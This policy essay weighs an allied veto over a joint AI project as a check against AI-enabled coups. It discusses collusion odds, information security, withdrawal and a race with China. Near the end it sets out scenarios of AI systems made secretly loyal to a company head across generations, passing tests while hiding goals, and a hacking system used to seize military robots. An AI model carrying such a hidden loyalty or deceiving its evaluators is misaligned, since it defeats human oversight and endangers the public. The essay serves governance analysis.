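Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups supplies most of the case for the first premise. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do those people's jobs and obeyed one leader, he would no longer need their consent. Forethought suggests, as one remedy, that countries share decisions about AI through agreements like the Quebec Agreement. It also recommends that legislatures and courts, and ideally allied nations, oversee any centralised AI project.

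A sceptic would answer that a president who can defy Congress and the Supreme Court is very unlikely to obey an ally such as the Netherlands. This seems right if the allies' veto exists only in a treaty, because the president could ignore the treaty as easily as he could ignore the courts.

The president can dismiss an inspector or a general, but he cannot dismiss an allied leader, such as the Dutch prime minister, whose country physically controls something he needs. Forethought also expects many would-be usurpers to act only when they see a clear chance. A foreign government with part of the key might be enough to stop them, though a determined leader would start by removing that obstacle.

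### Allied leaders who collude or give in

Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to resist autocracy better than a single democracy, because each government will fear domination by the others and insist on checks. It also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a single leader picked at random is much more likely to want to be one than the median leader of a group.

Under the founders' test, a president who intended to misuse the system would need five of the eight allies to go along with him. If each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least five would is about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,300.

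Real allies would not vote independently, because they share intelligence, fear the same adversaries and rely on the same American forces. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis in which all eight would agree to whatever Washington asked. The president's chance of success is then at least 5 per cent, more than a hundred times higher than if their votes were independent. He could also threaten to withdraw American troops, or offer allied leaders the same AI to use against their own opponents, and he would need to persuade only the five most willing governments.

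The allies could make this harder by not leaving each country's vote to a single leader. In 1945 Churchill gave Britain's consent without consulting his Cabinet. A treaty could require approval from a committee of each ally's parliament, including opposition members, so that a president would have to win over or frighten dozens of people instead of five. Committee approval would be slower and more likely to leak, but it seems worthwhile for the few decisions that could help someone seize power.

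### Enough information to vote, and secrecy against theft

Allies need to know about a system to vote sensibly on it, but each person who learns about it is another whom a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model in a country where the allies had no veto.

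But most of what allies need to know is of little use to a thief. To vote on a deployment, they need test results, a description of the intended use, and proof that the deployed system is the one they approved. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short number that is calculated from the model's weights and changes if anyone alters them. An ally that stored the fingerprint could not reconstruct the model from it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read training code at the site but could not take away any data or storage devices.

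These methods would work reasonably well for decisions that the possessor brings to a vote. They depend on the possessor allowing allied staff near the machines, because it could otherwise calculate the fingerprint from a different copy. American governments may not allow this. Even Forethought, which favours wide disclosure, gives allied countries lower priority. It thinks informing employees, officials, legislators and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes is essential, but would inform allies "where possible", along with academics and journalists.

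### Company ownership and American withdrawal

The American government owns the warheads it keeps in Europe, but private companies own the leading AI systems. A treaty between governments does not by itself bind a company, so Washington would need a law or contract requiring companies to wait for allied approval.

Amodei's proposed law would let the American government block a release, but only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It does not cover misuse by the government itself, so if allies objected because a president meant to use a system against his opponents, their refusal would have no effect under the law.

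Nationalisation would put the systems under a government that could sign a treaty, but Belfield thinks it is unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and they would fight expropriation in court. He prefers contracts with willing companies. The contracts could include an allied veto, and the company would remain a separate party that could also refuse. Forethought likewise wants contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous uses.

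This separation may not last. Forethought expects that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would hurriedly take over and leave allies out. A veto agreed in advance would give allies a claim to be included, but little more.

The United States could also leave. It would gain most by leaving just after the project succeeded, when it no longer needed the allies' money or engineers. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties can make sure the departing country loses the means to build superintelligence. Allies could ask for similar terms, but they would need a way to stop the United States from using the system during that year. Members would replace Forethought's interim treaty within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and by then the United States might see little reason to bargain.

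The best reply to this objection is that a president cannot leave a treaty secretly. Leaving would alert Congress, the public and the other members, and the president might lose the use of chips on allied soil. This gives the allies some protection, but the objection is still stronger than the reply, because a public warning would not shut down any AI system.

### Paralysis in a race with China

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that is still roughly right, a veto that stopped US progress for a year could give the lead to China, whose government the allies could not restrain. People who worry most about China therefore tend to think any foreign veto would help it.

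How often a veto would cause paralysis depends on how many allies must object to block a proposal. Suppose each of eight allies objects to one proposal in five, independently and sometimes for poor reasons. If one objection were enough, 83 per cent of proposals would fail. If four were needed, about 6 per cent would fail, but a dangerous proposal would go through if only three allies saw the danger.

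A temporary veto would ease this problem. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can tighten the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both council members approve it. An allied treaty could let any one ally delay a decision for thirty days and require four to block it permanently. Forethought says a joint project might have a longer lead over China, because it would combine several countries' money and chips. A longer lead would make short delays safer, if the allies did join and bureaucracy didn't slow the project enough to cancel the gain.

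The last premise depends on how much harm each delay does, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project makes 100 major decisions, one of which is an abuse that would do 1,000 units of harm. The allies have a 0.6 chance of stopping the abuse, but they also wrongly delay ten harmless decisions. The veto prevents 600 units of harm on average. If each delay does 5 units of harm, the delays do 50 in total and the veto is well worth having. If each does 100, because China is close behind, they do 1,000 and it isn't. Two people who disagreed only about the Chinese threat could therefore reasonably disagree about the veto.

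### Insiders who never ask for a vote

The calculation also assumes that someone asks the allies. A few of Forethought's scenarios show how much this matters.

In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. He does this openly, despite protests and resignations. If the systems came from a joint project, an allied vote on deployment could stop or at least delay them while courts and voters responded.

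In another, the head of an AI company has replaced its staff with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor until one runs military equipment. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. Allies would vote on deploying the military system, but they would probably approve it because it would pass its tests. Their approval might also make other people less suspicious.

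In a third scenario, a president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking system for themselves and use it to take over the military's AI-controlled robots. They never deploy the system in the ordinary sense, so under Forethought's treaty there would be nothing to vote on.

An allied veto is therefore mainly a check on decisions that governments make openly. Belfield argues, fairly, that secret plans are harder to carry out in a joint project, because the plotters must persuade or deceive their partners. But this applies only if the plotters need their partners' help, and ten people with a finished model and a few thousand chips in their own country may not need it.

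A joint project could also make a secret plot easier. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead of all others, only its own staff may know how to hide a loyalty in an AI system or detect one, and no rival developer's AI can check its systems. An international project that gave allies a vote would also create this monopoly. Forethought's coup report therefore recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks require it, and suggests that supporting frontier AI development in several countries would also spread power.

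In the calculation above, suppose that secrecy cuts the allies' chance of stopping the abuse from 0.6 to 0.05. The veto then prevents 50 units of harm, only as much as the delays cause even without a race. To prevent more, allies would need continuous access to records of who is using the system and for what. Forethought suggests that AI projects log risky internal work and require several people to approve tasks that use a lot of computing power. One of those people could be an allied official, who would be in much the same position as the American officer with a key at a Thor site if the computers could not start without the official's approval.
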